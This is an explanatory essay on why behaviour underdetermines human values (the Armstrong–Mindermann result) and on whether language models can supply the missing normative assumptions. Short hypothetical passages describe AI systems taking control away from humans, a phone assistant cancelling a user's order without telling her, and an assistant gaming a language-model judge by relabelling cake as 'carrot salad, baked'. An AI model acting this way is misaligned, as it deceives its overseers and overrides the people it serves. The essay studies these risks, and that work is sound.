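# Can pretrained models supply the assumptions needed to infer human values from behaviour?

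## Why behaviour alone does not show what a person values

Reward inference is the task of working out what an agent wants from what it does. Economists have practised a version of it since Paul Samuelson's work on revealed preference in the 1940s. Machine-learning researchers took it up around 2000 under the name inverse reinforcement learning, which remains the standard technical form. They want to infer people's goals from behaviour so that nobody has to write those goals by hand. People who build AI systems usually do write the system's goal by hand, and they often write it badly. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, a program trained to collect points went round in circles, crashing repeatedly, instead of following the course, because circling scored higher.

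People make mistakes, however, and their behaviour alone does not show which acts are mistakes. An interpreter, meaning any person or machine that infers goals from behaviour, has to decide which acts express what the person wants and which do not. Large models trained on human text and video seem to make such decisions easily, so some researchers hope these models can supply what behaviour leaves out. Others suspect that relying on them only moves an unchecked choice into the training data. Both positions depend on what is missing and why observing more behaviour does not supply it.

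### A salad, a cake and some definitions

Suppose a canteen takes lunch orders the evening before. A woman orders salad every evening. Every following noon, at the counter, she takes cake.

Her policy, π, is the rule for what she does in every situation. This small world has two situations, evening and counter, and her policy is salad in the evening and cake at the counter. A reward function, R, represents what she wants by giving a number to each combination of situation and act. The planner, p, is the process that turns a reward function into a policy, so p(R) = π. The planner includes all of her competence, biases and errors. Any pair (p, R) that yields the observed policy is a decomposition of it.

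This notation comes from Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann's 2017 paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. The paper assumes that the interpreter has complete knowledge of the policy and the environment. Such an interpreter can already predict everything the person will do, so more observation would not resolve any remaining uncertainty about what the person values.

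### The usual assumption

Inverse reinforcement learning normally avoids the difficulty by fixing the planner in advance. The simplest choice is a perfect planner, which always maximises the agent's reward. The more common choice is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which the agent picks an act with probability proportional to exp(β × value), and a higher β makes it choose better acts more reliably. The agent then makes small mistakes more often than large ones. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this fits various data on human behaviour better than strict optimality does.

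It is still standard to assume that people act more or less rationally. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies how to infer players' rewards from their play, and assumes that the players are at least approximately optimal. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises AI researchers for often taking rational choice theory for granted when they learn preferences from behaviour.

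The canteen example shows where the assumption of noisy rationality fails. Over twenty days, the woman makes forty choices, twenty of salad and twenty of cake. If reward depends only on the food, the best-fitting noisy chooser values salad and cake equally and picks at random each time. This model gives the observed sequence a probability of one half to the fortieth power, about one in a trillion, even though her behaviour was perfectly regular. An interpreter can improve the fit by letting reward depend on the place as well, but then she wants salad in the evening and cake at the counter, and none of her choices is a mistake. Neither model can represent a mistake that she makes the same way every day. Biases produce repeated errors of this kind, which, as Armstrong and Mindermann put it, throw off the inference.

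Earlier researchers recognised this and modelled particular biases, such as hyperbolic discounting (overweighting whatever is immediate), which they inferred alongside the preferences. This helps with the biases they included, but it doesn't show which biases should be included.

### Five decompositions of one lunch

If we don't specify the planner, very different explanations fit the same two choices. In the table, the three explanations with Greek or Latin letters are the paper's "degenerate" pairs, and the other two are explanations a friend might give.

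| Decomposition | Reward function | Planner | Evening | Counter | Help that the reward function calls for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, (p_g, R_π) | 1 for salad in the evening and for cake at the counter, 0 for anything else | Takes the act with the highest immediate reward | Salad | Cake | Leave her alone |
| Negated greedy, (−p_g, −R_π) | −1 for those same two acts, 0 for anything else | Takes the act with the lowest immediate reward | Salad | Cake | Reverse both choices |
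| Indifferent, (p_π, 0) | 0 for everything | Gives salad, then cake, whatever the reward function | Salad | Cake | None, since nothing matters to her |
| Wants salad, errs at the counter | 1 for salad, 0 for cake, in both places | Takes the best act in the evening; takes cake at the counter whatever the reward function | Salad | Cake | Hold her to the order |
| Wants cake, errs when ordering ahead | 1 for cake, 0 for salad, in both places | Orders salad in the evening whatever the reward function; takes the best act at the counter | Salad | Cake | Change the order to cake |

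All five explanations predict the same choices every day. The last two are both psychologically familiar: either she has good intentions and a weakness for cake, or she orders what looks respectable and eats what she likes. A phone assistant that accepted the first would lock in her salad order and perhaps steer her away from the desserts, while one that accepted the second would cancel the salad without telling her. If the assistant accepted the wrong explanation, it would work against her every day, and nothing in her behaviour would reveal the mistake.

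Asking her would not settle what she values. Suppose she says on the way out that she wishes she had stuck to the salad. The remark is useful evidence if she is sincere and knows what she values. But speaking is also behaviour, so the remark is part of her policy, and each decomposition can be extended to explain it. The greedy reward function now includes a reward of 1 for making that remark at that moment. In the cake story, her evening habit of sounding respectable now extends to conversation. To treat the remark as a report on her values, the interpreter must already assume something about when people's reports are true.

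Commenters on Armstrong's later post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gave two examples. An AI might conclude that a man who drinks coffee all day would rather drink less but cannot wake up without it, which most people would consider sensible. The same method could lead it to conclude that people want heroin, because those who try it then behave as though they want it, and that abstaining is the mistake. Each conclusion fits the observed behaviour when combined with a suitable model of human error.

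Behaviour can also fail to show what a person values when someone else manipulates it. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a system that shows people a manipulative advertisement and, when they buy the product, infers that they like it. The purchases fit a decomposition in which the buyers are rational and their reward function favours whatever is advertised. They also fit one in which the buyers have a stable reward function and the advertisement led them to act against it. Worse, a system that correctly concludes that a person is irrational can often increase that person's reward by taking the decision away from them. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore warn that a robot trying to satisfy human preferences might take control away from humans.

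### Every reward function fits every policy

The five rows are a sample from a much larger set. By Theorem 1 of the paper, for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

To prove this, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it is given. Then p(R) = π for any R. So the woman at the counter might want soup, or want the canteen closed, and some planner would still turn that desire into salad at night and cake at noon. The second half of the theorem is that if a planner can produce π, some reward function makes it do so. Observing the policy therefore rules out no reward functions and few planners.

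Bayesian reasoning does not solve this problem. Weighing reward functions by how well they explain a policy requires the likelihood P(π | R), which is the sum over planners Σ P(π | R, p) P(p). This sum cannot be calculated without P(p), a prior over how people turn wants into acts. If two pairs of planner and reward function both yield the policy exactly, the data multiply their probabilities by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays at the interpreter's prior ratio even after a lifetime of observation. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as an instance of Hume's point that no statement of what ought to be follows from statements of what is, unless some further premise joins them.

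How much could a wrong guess cost? The measure is regret, in a technical sense: the score that the best possible policy would achieve under the true reward function, minus the score of the policy actually followed. The paper takes over a bound that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for agents whose reward signal has been corrupted. For any policy π that a helper might follow,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

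In words, whatever the helper does, some reward function makes its conduct at least half as bad as the worst conduct possible.

The half comes from comparing any reward function R with its negative, −R. Every point that the helper's policy gains under R it loses under −R, so the policy's score cancels when we add the two regrets, leaving the gap between the best and worst possible scores under R. At least one of the regrets must therefore be at least half that gap. Choosing the R with the widest gap gives the bound.

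Suppose a helper in the canteen decides both the evening order and the noon meal, and each scores between −1 and 1. The worst possible regret is 4, the difference between a total of 2 and a total of −2. Suppose also that there are only two candidate reward functions, "salad 1, cake −1" and the reverse. A helper that arranges salad both times could have a regret of 4. A helper that arranges one of each scores zero under either candidate, so its regret is always 2, and no policy has a lower worst-case regret. If the true reward function may also depend on the place, even arranging one of each can lead to a regret of 4.

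A reviewer for NIPS 2018, where the paper appeared, thought it gave this part too much weight. The reviewer wrote that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the bound, and that a planner that distorts a reward function is closely analogous to a channel that corrupts one. This criticism seems fair, and it is not very surprising that nothing can be inferred without assumptions. The reviewer thought the paper's real contribution was its treatment of simplicity, since an informed reader would expect an assumption of simplicity to solve the problem.

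### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

Infinitely many theories can fit the same data, and scientists choose among them partly by Occam's razor, the preference for simple theories. According to the paper, Occam's razor does not rule out contrived explanations of behaviour such as "her planner is a machine that maps every desire to salad and then cake", because these are surprisingly the simple ones.

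Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. Applying p to R recovers the policy and takes almost no extra code, so no decomposition can be much shorter than the policy itself. The degenerate pairs are almost that short. Given a program for π, the indifferent planner ignores its input and runs π. The reward function R_π runs π and returns 1 if the act matches and 0 otherwise, and the greedy planner is a loop that keeps the act with the highest reward. Each pair adds only a few lines to the program for π.

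The formal version needs a condition on the programming language, because complexity depends on the language and one can rig a language to give any favoured object a one-character name. A language is called c-reasonable if converting any decomposition to any of the three degenerate pairs, or to its own negation, never lengthens the description by more than c bits. Proposition 7 follows because converting the policy's shortest decomposition into any degenerate pair adds at most c bits, so all three pairs lie within c bits of the minimum.

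Proposition 8, which concerns negation, raises a more serious problem. The planner −p, defined by −p(R) = p(−R), does with any reward function what p would do with the opposite one. Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. So whenever (p, R) is a decomposition of π, (−p, −R) is too, and it predicts the same behaviour while assigning the person the opposite values. In a c-reasonable language, the lengths of the two decompositions differ by at most c.

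The same negation works for the woman who wants salad and errs at the counter. Negating her reward function gives −1 for salad and 0 for cake. Adding 1 to both values changes no preference and gives 0 for salad and 1 for cake, which is the cake lover's reward function. The negated planner chooses the worst option in the evening and takes cake at the counter regardless of the reward. So the explanation that she wants salad and errs at the counter is nearly the same length as the explanation that she wants cake and errs in the evening. A helper that relies on simplicity therefore has little basis for choosing between them, even though they call for opposite help.

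How strongly a simplicity prior can favour one of the two stories depends on c. The usual prior halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit, so a difference of c bits changes the odds by a factor of 2 to the power c. If c were 20, the prior could favour one story by about a million to one. The proposition allows such a lopsided prior, but it implies that observation will never correct it and gives no reason why the shorter story should be true.

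Other ways of measuring complexity do not obviously make Occam's razor work. An appendix to the paper covers measures that count running time as well as length. Under these, the indifferent pair still has low complexity because it runs about as fast as the policy itself, and the other two do too if planners can read the reward function's code. Penalising only the planner's complexity, or only the reward function's, fails because each degenerate pair has one trivial half. Requiring the two halves to have similar complexity would exclude all three pairs, but it would still allow combinations of them, such as one that treats a woman as indifferent in the evening and greedy at the counter.

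### What the paper proves and what it conjectures

According to the propositions, the degenerate pairs have close to the minimum complexity. Occam's razor clearly favours them only if the sensible pair, the one that matches human judgement about her wants and lapses, is much more complex. The paper argues that it is, but labels this a conjecture.

Part of the argument is that human bias is complicated. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A full decomposition must specify how strong this effect is, in whom, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A degenerate pair needs no such detail, since under it the gap between what a person does and the best they could do is the same at every step. Armstrong and Mindermann add that a decomposition requires choices that the policy does not determine,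 because people disagree about what counts as irrational. They also note that philosophers and economists have long looked for a rule for inferring values from behaviour, and nobody has an explicit one that works.

These considerations are suggestive but incomplete. For the argument to work, the sensible pair must be more complicated than the shortest program for the behaviour, not merely complicated. Human behaviour may come from something like goals pursued with particular faults, and the shortest program for it may spell out those goals and faults. The degenerate pairs, which all contain the policy, would then have to contain that program too, and would be slightly longer than the sensible pair. Proposition 7 does not rule this out. The best answer is the point about unsettled choices, since information that the policy leaves open must add some length, but this is an informal argument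 rather than a proof.

The NIPS reviewer who liked the treatment of simplicity made a related objection, that the submitted version relied on a strong assumption about the complexity of bias given the policy, and on a constant that might be large enough to make the results meaningless. After the authors replied, the reviewer found their explanation of the assumption convincing and raised the score. Another reviewer remained unenthusiastic, noting that the paper makes strong claims about humans but includes no experiments on them.

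If the conjecture were false, Occam's razor would be more useful for ruling out the degenerate pairs. But Proposition 8 would still hold, so the sensible pair would still have a negated counterpart whose complexity is within c bits of its own. A helper would need something other than simplicity to choose between them.

### Milder ambiguities

Researchers knew before 2017 that behaviour underdetermines reward, but most of the ambiguities they knew about are less alarming. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a classification of these from Amin and Singh. The first kind arises because adding a constant to a reward function, or multiplying it by a positive number, does not change how it ranks outcomes. This ambiguity is harmless, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The second kind comes from watching an agent in too few environments. Someone who always takes the only dish on offer, for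 example, reveals nothing about her taste in food. If the agent is optimal, observing it under enough different conditions resolves this second ambiguity.

Even when the planner is known and noisily rational and the environment is fixed, rewards can be recovered only up to "shaping", according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026). Adding any function of the current state, minus its discounted expected value at the next state, leaves the policy unchanged, so more data cannot remove the ambiguity. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) identifies one member of the resulting family as the logarithm of the policy itself, a reward function that restates the behaviour as the goal. This resembles the greedy pair, although here the planner is assumed to be noisily rational.

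Reward shaping is harmless while the environment stays the same, but when it changes, reward functions that previously implied the same behaviour can imply different behaviour. As a remedy, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes experiments that put people in new environments and observe how they adapt.

This remedy fails when the planner is left open. Suppose the canteen moves the cakes to the back and the woman now eats her salad. Formally, this adds one more entry to her policy, and Theorem 1 applies to the longer policy as it did to the shorter one. She may love cake but dislike walking. Most people would see the change as strong support for the explanation that she has a weakness for icing, because they already have views about temptation and how it fades with distance. Experiments of this kind are powerful, but only when combined with such views.

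Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the inferred reward function will be used. One NIPS reviewer observed that engineers mostly use inverse reinforcement learning to copy someone who is good at a task, and that existing methods copy well enough without recovering the true reward. All five decompositions of the lunch are equally good for copying. The choice between them matters when a machine should do better than the person by the person's own standards.

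In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong imagines a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle about exactly as general relativity requires. No evidence will ever favour general relativity over this theory, but physicists need not care, because both give the right predictions. Evidence also cannot distinguish between two sets of preferences that predict the same behaviour. The choice between them still matters, however, because a powerful system that maximised one could produce a very different world from a system that maximised the other.

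### The information argument

Armstrong later gave a shorter argument for the conclusion in the post *Preferences and biases, the information argument*. A person's biases and preferences together contain more information than the person's behaviour, or even their full policy, so deducing them requires information from another source. In the canteen example, an interpreter who knows the policy perfectly still faces five candidates. If these start out equally likely, picking one takes log₂ 5, or about 2.3, more bits.

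A commenter doubted the premise because human behaviour contains a vast amount of information, most of which people ordinarily dismiss as irrelevant to beliefs and preferences, such as the exact path of a hand towards a plate. The commenter argued that describing someone as an agent with goals is a simplification, so the description should be shorter than one of the behaviour itself. Someone replied that "humans are always fully rational and always take the action they want to" already explains all behaviour completely, and is strictly simpler than any explanation that mentions bias.

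The commenter and Armstrong are measuring different things. The commenter means a summary of values that omits most detail, which may well be short. Armstrong means a decomposition that reproduces the policy exactly, including hand movements, and also sorts it into wants and errors. A complete decomposition cannot contain appreciably less information than the policy, because the policy follows from it. Whether it contains appreciably more depends on whether some short rule could do the sorting from the policy alone, which is the same question that Conjecture 9 of the paper addresses. The information argument therefore makes the conclusion easier to see but no more secure. The commenter's summary also requires an assumption, because someone has to decide which details to omit.

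### Normative assumptions, and models as a source of them

A normative assumption is an assumption about what counts as a goal or a mistake, and observation alone cannot supply it. Formally, it is anything that favours one decomposition over another when both yield the same policy. One example is that people are noisily rational. Another is that choices made in advance show what a person wants better than choices made in front of the food, which would imply that the person in the lunch example wants the salad. An interpreter may state the assumption as a rule or as a reward prior, which is a set of probabilities assigned to candidate reward functions, or to whole decompositions, before observing the behaviour.

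Inferring anything from behaviour requires some assumption, but it need not be about the planner. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes research on professional tennis players that takes the reward as known, 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. Given that reward, researchers can use the players' serves to estimate what they believe about their own chances.

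The assumption can also concern the reasoning behind the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker hand in which Alice, with a full house, calls a confident Bob. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that he probably has a weaker hand. Or she may be attracted to him, want him to win, and have judged from his manner that he will. The call fits both reward functions, even though they are exact opposites. Someone who could read the procedure in her head might see whether it uses information from the cards or from Bob's face. Even then, they would have to assume that the part of the procedure that seems to represent the cards really does.

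People constantly judge what others want without such access, and they often agree. Since Theorem 1 applies to human interpreters as much as artificial ones, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that humans must share priors that go beyond simplicity and were not learned from observation. They see this as grounds for hope, because if a small set of normative assumptions is enough, data may be able to settle the rest.

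An assumption can also be short even when what it describes is long, if it can refer to something already written down. In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, Armstrong suggests that an AI that understood human concepts might need little more than an instruction to read a collection of psychology research and treat it as roughly true. When a commenter asked whether this would produce the right assumptions, the answer was no, though it would come much closer than other approaches and could perhaps be refined.

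Models that learn from human writing are the obvious candidates for such a reader. Developers train a base model only to predict a very large body of text, images and video, called the pretraining corpus, so it only continues material of the kind found there. A post-trained model is a base model trained further, on instructions, ratings or written principles, to behave as an assistant. Developers often apply the ratings through a reward model, a separate model, usually built on a language model, that learns from human comparisons to score outputs. Its scores are not any particular person's reward function. A post-trained model asked about the woman in the canteen will probably produce a fluent account of temptation and good intentions. This account relies on a normative assumption introduced somewhere between the corpus and the answer.

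## The view that language models supply the missing assumptions

Stuart Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot reveal a person's goals. In an early 2023 post, *Large language models can provide "normative assumptions" for learning human preferences*, Armstrong argued that language models overcome this problem. The two claims are compatible because the impossibility result applies to an interpreter who sees only behaviour, whereas language models learn from a huge amount of writing in which people explain one another's behaviour.

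The post answers an objection from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote one of the first papers on inverse reinforcement learning.

### Kasparov against a computer, and a father against his daughter

According to Armstrong, Russell doubted that the result mattered in practice. Russell's example was a game that the chess champion Garry Kasparov won against the computer Deep Blue in 1997. If any planner is allowed, an interpreter can claim that Kasparov was trying to lose and failed. Russell thought this interpretation was ridiculous, and Armstrong agrees.

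Russell gave a fuller version in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Human Compatible* (2019). He imagines a Kasparov who wants to lose every game, but whose decision-making is so reversed that he plays the best moves he can and jumps up and down when he wins. This is the negated decomposition, (−p, −R). Russell traces the idea to the philosopher Donald Davidson, and objects that it makes the word "preference" meaningless. He asks in what sense a player who resigned every time he could checkmate in one move would want to win.

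Russell's remedy is to assume what he calls "minimal rationality," meaning that people will generally make the obvious choice when there is one. Someone who takes a $1,000 bill rather than a lump of coal prefers the money. An interpreter can start with easy cases like this and use them to interpret hard ones, such as Lee Sedol's losses to the Go program AlphaGo. Lee surely wanted to win, but he couldn't calculate the winning moves.

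Minimal rationality is itself a normative assumption, so Russell's position is closer to Armstrong's than it first appears. When the interviewer raised Armstrong's work, Russell called the difference perhaps a matter of emphasis. His rule excludes the reversed Kasparov, but it helps much less with the woman in the canteen. Neither of her choices requires calculation, so under the rule both show what she wants and neither is a mistake. Russell acknowledges in the same interview that people suffer from weakness of will, but an interpreter who thinks one of her choices is a lapse needs a further assumption to say which.

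Armstrong replies to the Kasparov example by describing chess games against his own young daughter. He played below his best, and sometimes he tried to lose without making it too obvious. Sometimes he won anyway, because he couldn't get her to see the trick he had left open to her. So the explanation that was absurd for Kasparov in 1997, that he meant to lose and won by accident, was true of some of Armstrong's games at home. The difference is the context. Kasparov was a world champion playing in public with $700,000 at stake, and Armstrong doubts that Kasparov would play his strongest chess against his own daughter for Monopoly money.

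Armstrong adds that real dollars and Monopoly dollars are both colourful pieces of paper or cloth, and that the greater value of the first is not an objective fact about the universe. This slightly understates what an observer could learn from behaviour. Someone who knew nothing of money could notice that people work all week for one kind of paper and leave the other in a box. But watching could not supply the step from "people go to great lengths for this" to "people want this", which is where the impossibility result applies.

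Russell also argues that to understand what people do, one has to know their commitments and the larger activities these belong to. In the interview he points out that he could have taken out his phone and started trading stocks, and that nobody should wonder why he didn't, because he had agreed to do the podcast. Human writing is full of information about commitments, such as what a champion owes his sponsors or what a parent hopes for from an evening's chess.

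### The GPT-3 prompts

To test whether a model could use such context, Armstrong gave GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, two short stories. In the first, Kasparov plays Deep Blue for a $700,000 prize and moves his queen to d3, when d4 would have been better. Armstrong asked for a best guess about whether Kasparov really wanted to win the match. GPT-3 answered that he definitely did, since he was a renowned grandmaster who was passionate about chess and was playing for money and prestige.

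The second story has the same move and question, but Kasparov's opponent is his young daughter, "who he was trying to encourage to play chess". The model's answer was more hesitant this time: Kasparov's intentions were hard to determine, but he probably cared more about encouraging his daughter and having her enjoy the game than about winning.

The bad move is the same in both stories, so the change in GPT-3's answer must come from the context, as it would with a human reader. But the second prompt states that Kasparov was trying to encourage the girl, which left GPT-3 little to infer. A harder test would have mentioned only her age.

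Armstrong reports that GPT-3 did reasonably well on a few other examples. In one, a narrator grows red in the face and shouts insults at some people, and Armstrong asked whether the narrator wished to help them. GPT-3's answer was no, on the grounds that insults usually show anger or frustration. When he asked whether any context would change this, GPT-3 produced one in which the people had done something wrong and the narrator might have been trying to make them aware of their mistake.

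The test used a handful of prompts, with no scoring and no comparison group, and GPT-3 is now several generations old. Armstrong claimed only that it had some judgement and that its successors would have more. Other researchers have since tested such judgements systematically. The prompts are now mainly useful for showing what kind of question Armstrong thought a model could answer.

One commenter repeated Armstrong's tests on two versions of GPT-3. Text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained further on human feedback, gave the same results. The original version, davinci, produced a huge range of creative but unhelpful continuations. The commenter pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed the details of the feedback training and could have used different people working to different specifications. So at least some of the sensible answers may have depended on choices OpenAI's staff made after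 pretraining.

### Why Armstrong thinks both claims stand

Armstrong's central claim is that language models have learned descriptions of human normative assumptions, both explicit and implicit, from human text, and that people can elicit them. An explicit one might be a line in an advice column saying that a man who sets three alarms and sleeps through them all does want to get up. Implicit ones are probably far more common. When a novelist writes "she gave in and had the cake", the verb "gave in" implies that eating the cake was a lapse.

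In the 2019 interview, Russell also treats human writing as a source, saying that everything people have ever written down and every film they have made contains information about human behaviour and therefore about human preferences. For him the writing is more behaviour, which an interpreter still has to decompose. In Armstrong's proposal the writing already contains decompositions, because the people who wrote it were interpreting each other. Only Armstrong's use avoids the impossibility result, because a large stock of interpretations can supply the missing prior over planners, while more behaviour would only extend the policy that has to be decomposed.

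The user still has to add one premise, that the interpretations usually found in human writing are roughly right. Critics object that this only moves the choice into the training data. The best reply on Armstrong's behalf is that every interpreter must get this premise from somewhere, and that people already assess the alternatives by ordinary human judgement. They reject the reversed Kasparov because the story clashes with what they know about champions and prizes, not because of an experiment. Armstrong and Mindermann used the same standard to pick out the sensible decomposition. If human judgement is the target, a model that reproduces it across millions of contexts is a better source of assumptions than any rule short enough to write down.

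Another commenter suggested doing without normative assumptions. The interpreter could instead use the fact that natural selection produced people, so their rewards should correlate with reproductive success, and their decision-making, though imperfect, should be efficient. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered a related idea, which redefines biases as the best use of limited brainpower in ancestral environments. They objected that it seems extremely difficult in practice, and that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they regard as certainly false. In the canteen, an interpreter guided by reproductive success in ancestral environments would presumably favour the cake for its calories. That answer may be right, but the interpreter would have reached it by assuming that people want what they evolved to seek.

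### The proposal as a procedure

The post stops at answers in words. To use them in reward inference, an interpreter could proceed as follows.

1. Describe the behaviour and its context in words, including who is involved and what is at stake.
2. Ask the model for the person's likely goal, and for the main alternatives with rough probabilities.
3. Ask what further facts would change the answer, and find out as many of them as possible.
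4. Use the resulting probabilities as a reward prior.

The middle steps follow a suggestion in the comments, apparently from Armstrong, to ask a system like ChatGPT what the person's preferences are, how to check that prediction, and what else one would need to know.

Suppose an interpreter describes the woman in the canteen to a model, which assigns a probability of 80 per cent to her wanting the salad and weakening at the counter, and 20 per cent to her wanting the cake and ordering salad for appearances. (These numbers are invented.) If the interpreter asks what would change these probabilities, the model's answer might include whether her colleagues can see the orders and what happens to the salad. If the order list hangs on the office wall, the second explanation becomes more likely. If she takes the salad home to her husband, both explanations are wrong. That possibility was not among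 the five decompositions, and a model that can add candidates to the interpreter's list is useful for that reason alone.

As before, the evening order and the noon meal each score 1 if she gets what she wants and −1 otherwise. Without a prior, the cautious policy was to arrange one salad and one cake. With the prior, two salads have an expected score of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, so they are the better bet. If the cake story is true, however, two salads still lead to a regret of 4, the worst possible. The impossibility result can therefore remain true even though the prior helps the helper choose, because the prior changes which policy looks best on average but not the worst case.

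This is also a reason to keep the 20 per cent rather than act only on the more likely explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research by Milli and colleagues showing that a mistaken model of someone's reward function can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

A prior is what one believes before seeing the behaviour, but in the fourth step the model answers after reading a description of it. This makes no difference in the canteen example, because both stories predict the woman's choices exactly, so the odds in the answer are also the prior odds. But if the candidates fit the behaviour only loosely, an interpreter who took the answer as a prior and then updated on the same behaviour would count the evidence twice.

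A more serious weakness is that the result depends on how the writer describes the behaviour. "She takes the cake" and "she gives in to the cake" report the same act, but the second already includes the judgement the model is supposed to make, much as the prompt about Kasparov's daughter did.

### Running the model the other way

A commenter who referred to the impossibility paper as "our paper", and so was presumably Mindermann, proposed using the model in the opposite direction. Instead of asking which goal explains some behaviour, the interpreter asks what a person with a given goal would do, and then works backwards by Bayes' rule. For behaviour b in context c,

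P(R | b, c) ∝ P(b | R, c) × P(R | c).

The model supplies the first factor on the right, the probability of the behaviour given the goal. An interpreter could describe in words someone who has the goal, then read off the probability the model assigns to each continuation. Developers would train a new system on the reward function inferred this way, and that system could outperform the people whose behaviour they had observed.

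The first factor is the likelihood, which Armstrong and Mindermann found to be undefined without a prior over planners. Human writing shows people pursuing their goals with their usual faults, so a model that predicts this writing well has in effect averaged over human planners. For example, it would give a low probability to a man who wants to lose at chess but plays brilliantly by mistake for twenty years, because people seldom write about such men.

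In the canteen example, the interpreter would describe to the model a woman who wants to eat salad for lunch, then ask how likely she is to order salad the evening before and to take cake at the counter. Suppose the model gives probabilities of 0.95 and 0.3. For a woman who wants cake, suppose it gives 0.2 and 0.95. The products are 0.285 and 0.19, so one day's lunch favours the hypothesis that she wants salad by 1.5 to 1. If the interpreter treats twenty such days as independent, the odds rise to 1.5 to the twentieth power, or about 3,300 to 1. These odds are far too high, because whatever made her order salad on Monday probably made her order it on Tuesday as well. The interpreter should therefore ask the model to predict the whole sequence at once.

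The two routes make different assumptions about the training text. The direct route needs text in which writers infer people's goals from their behaviour, usually correctly. The commenter thought this unreliable because sentences like "this person did X, so their goal must be Y" are rare, and are inaccurate or incomplete since goals are hard to put into words. Behaviour seems easier to describe, so the inverted route relies on text that describes what people did, in cases where the reader also knows their goals.

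That advantage is real but smaller than it looks. A model can learn what people who want salad do only if someone has already identified certain people as wanting salad. A novelist decides what a character wants, then makes the character act as the plot requires. In a memoir or a news report, somebody has inferred the goal from behaviour or taken the person's word for it. The inverted route therefore still relies on human attributions of values, but at an earlier stage, where they are harder to see.

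The commenter also raised some practical problems. A language model needs the goal in words, but a system that will maximise the goal needs a function from situations to numbers. A person's true reward function is probably too complex to resemble any description in the training text, so the model might predict badly when given it. It was also unclear how to invert a language model in practice, and several goals might explain the same behaviour equally well. The commenter hoped that more varied behaviour would settle this last problem. It could help here because the language model already fixes how people turn goals into actions, which was left open in the general case. Someone, apparently Armstrong, replied that a language model already maps behaviour to goals directly. The participants did not settle which route is better.

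### Later versions of the view

By 2026 some writers were stating the view with more confidence. *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) argues that ten years earlier nobody could convey to a computer what they meant or preferred, and that now they can. A programmer once had to define "happiness" in code, but a language model learns the meaning from how people use the word in its training data, along with many of the values and moral intuitions embedded in that usage. In the post's example, a child asks where to find the farm that the family dog went to, and a model correctly infers that it should tell the child to ask their parents. Like the chess game with the daughter, this depends on knowing something that nobody says, that parents use the farm to avoid telling a child that the dog has died. The post calls the problem tractable but not solved, and is mainly about instructions. Someone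 who gives an instruction has at least tried to say what they want, which the woman in the canteen has not.

Roboticists have put a narrower version of this view into practice. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model to help determine which of several reward functions a person meant to convey in a demonstration to a robot arm.

Economists have asked a language model about preferences directly. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) presented pairs of life stories to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and to a broadly representative sample of Americans, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The lives differed in things such as income, longevity and working conditions. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

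This supports the view that training on human writing gives a model information about human preferences. The evidence is weaker than it may sound, because a model could get this result by knowing only what most people choose. If 70 per cent of people prefer the first life, a model that always picks it matches a random person 70 per cent of the time, while two random people match each other only 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The result is also about what people choose when asked, so anyone inferring their values still has to decide whether some of those choices are mistakes.

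### Words, things and new situations

Armstrong attached two caveats to his proposal in 2023. The first is that a language model works on descriptions, so someone has to make sure the words refer to the right things in the world, a problem known as symbol grounding. A system might handle the phrase "ensure human flourishing" well in text even if "human" and "flourishing" don't refer to the same things in the system as they do for people.

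One commenter did not see this as an obstacle, arguing that a model that learns the patterns of language also learns about the world. For example, "dogs are mammals" is more common in text than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are mammals. The reply, again apparently from Armstrong, was that the problem would remain even if a system represented the world correctly. If its goals are phrased in words, it will be under pressure to let their meanings shift towards whatever is easiest to achieve. The commenter answered that this could happen only if the system pursuing the goal also controlled how the words were interpreted. The next reply warned that if the two were separated, the system pursuing the goal could manipulate or fool the one interpreting the words.

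Suppose a canteen assistant writes the menu and earns reward whenever a language model classifies the woman's lunch as a salad. The assistant could list the carrot cake as "carrot salad, baked". Even if the language model understood the word "salad" perfectly, it could misclassify the cake, because its only input is the menu. The commenter's point about dogs does not help here, because it concerns text that people wrote with no interest in misleading the model.

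The second caveat is that nobody has definitions of "human" or "flourishing" that cover every future situation, so an AI would have to extend these concepts roughly as people would. Armstrong was already working on this problem, called concept extrapolation, at Aligned AI. He discussed it in the AXRP episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). The same commenter again expected little difficulty, at least for concepts that correspond to natural divisions in the world. Others in the thread noted that people already mean different things by "flourishing".

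Armstrong now treats the second caveat as the main problem. In *Value generalisation theory of change*, a pair of posts from 2026, he argues that most AI alignment failures, including failures of symbol grounding, are failures to extend values correctly. People define their goals in terms of features of their model of the world, such as money, lives and happiness. When the world changes so much that the model no longer fits, the goals are no longer well defined. His examples include uploaded minds, hive minds and mixtures of humans and language models. He also observes that language models go wrong when verbal descriptions stop matching reality. In the second post he adds that an AI may know which course humans would consider best and still not follow it.

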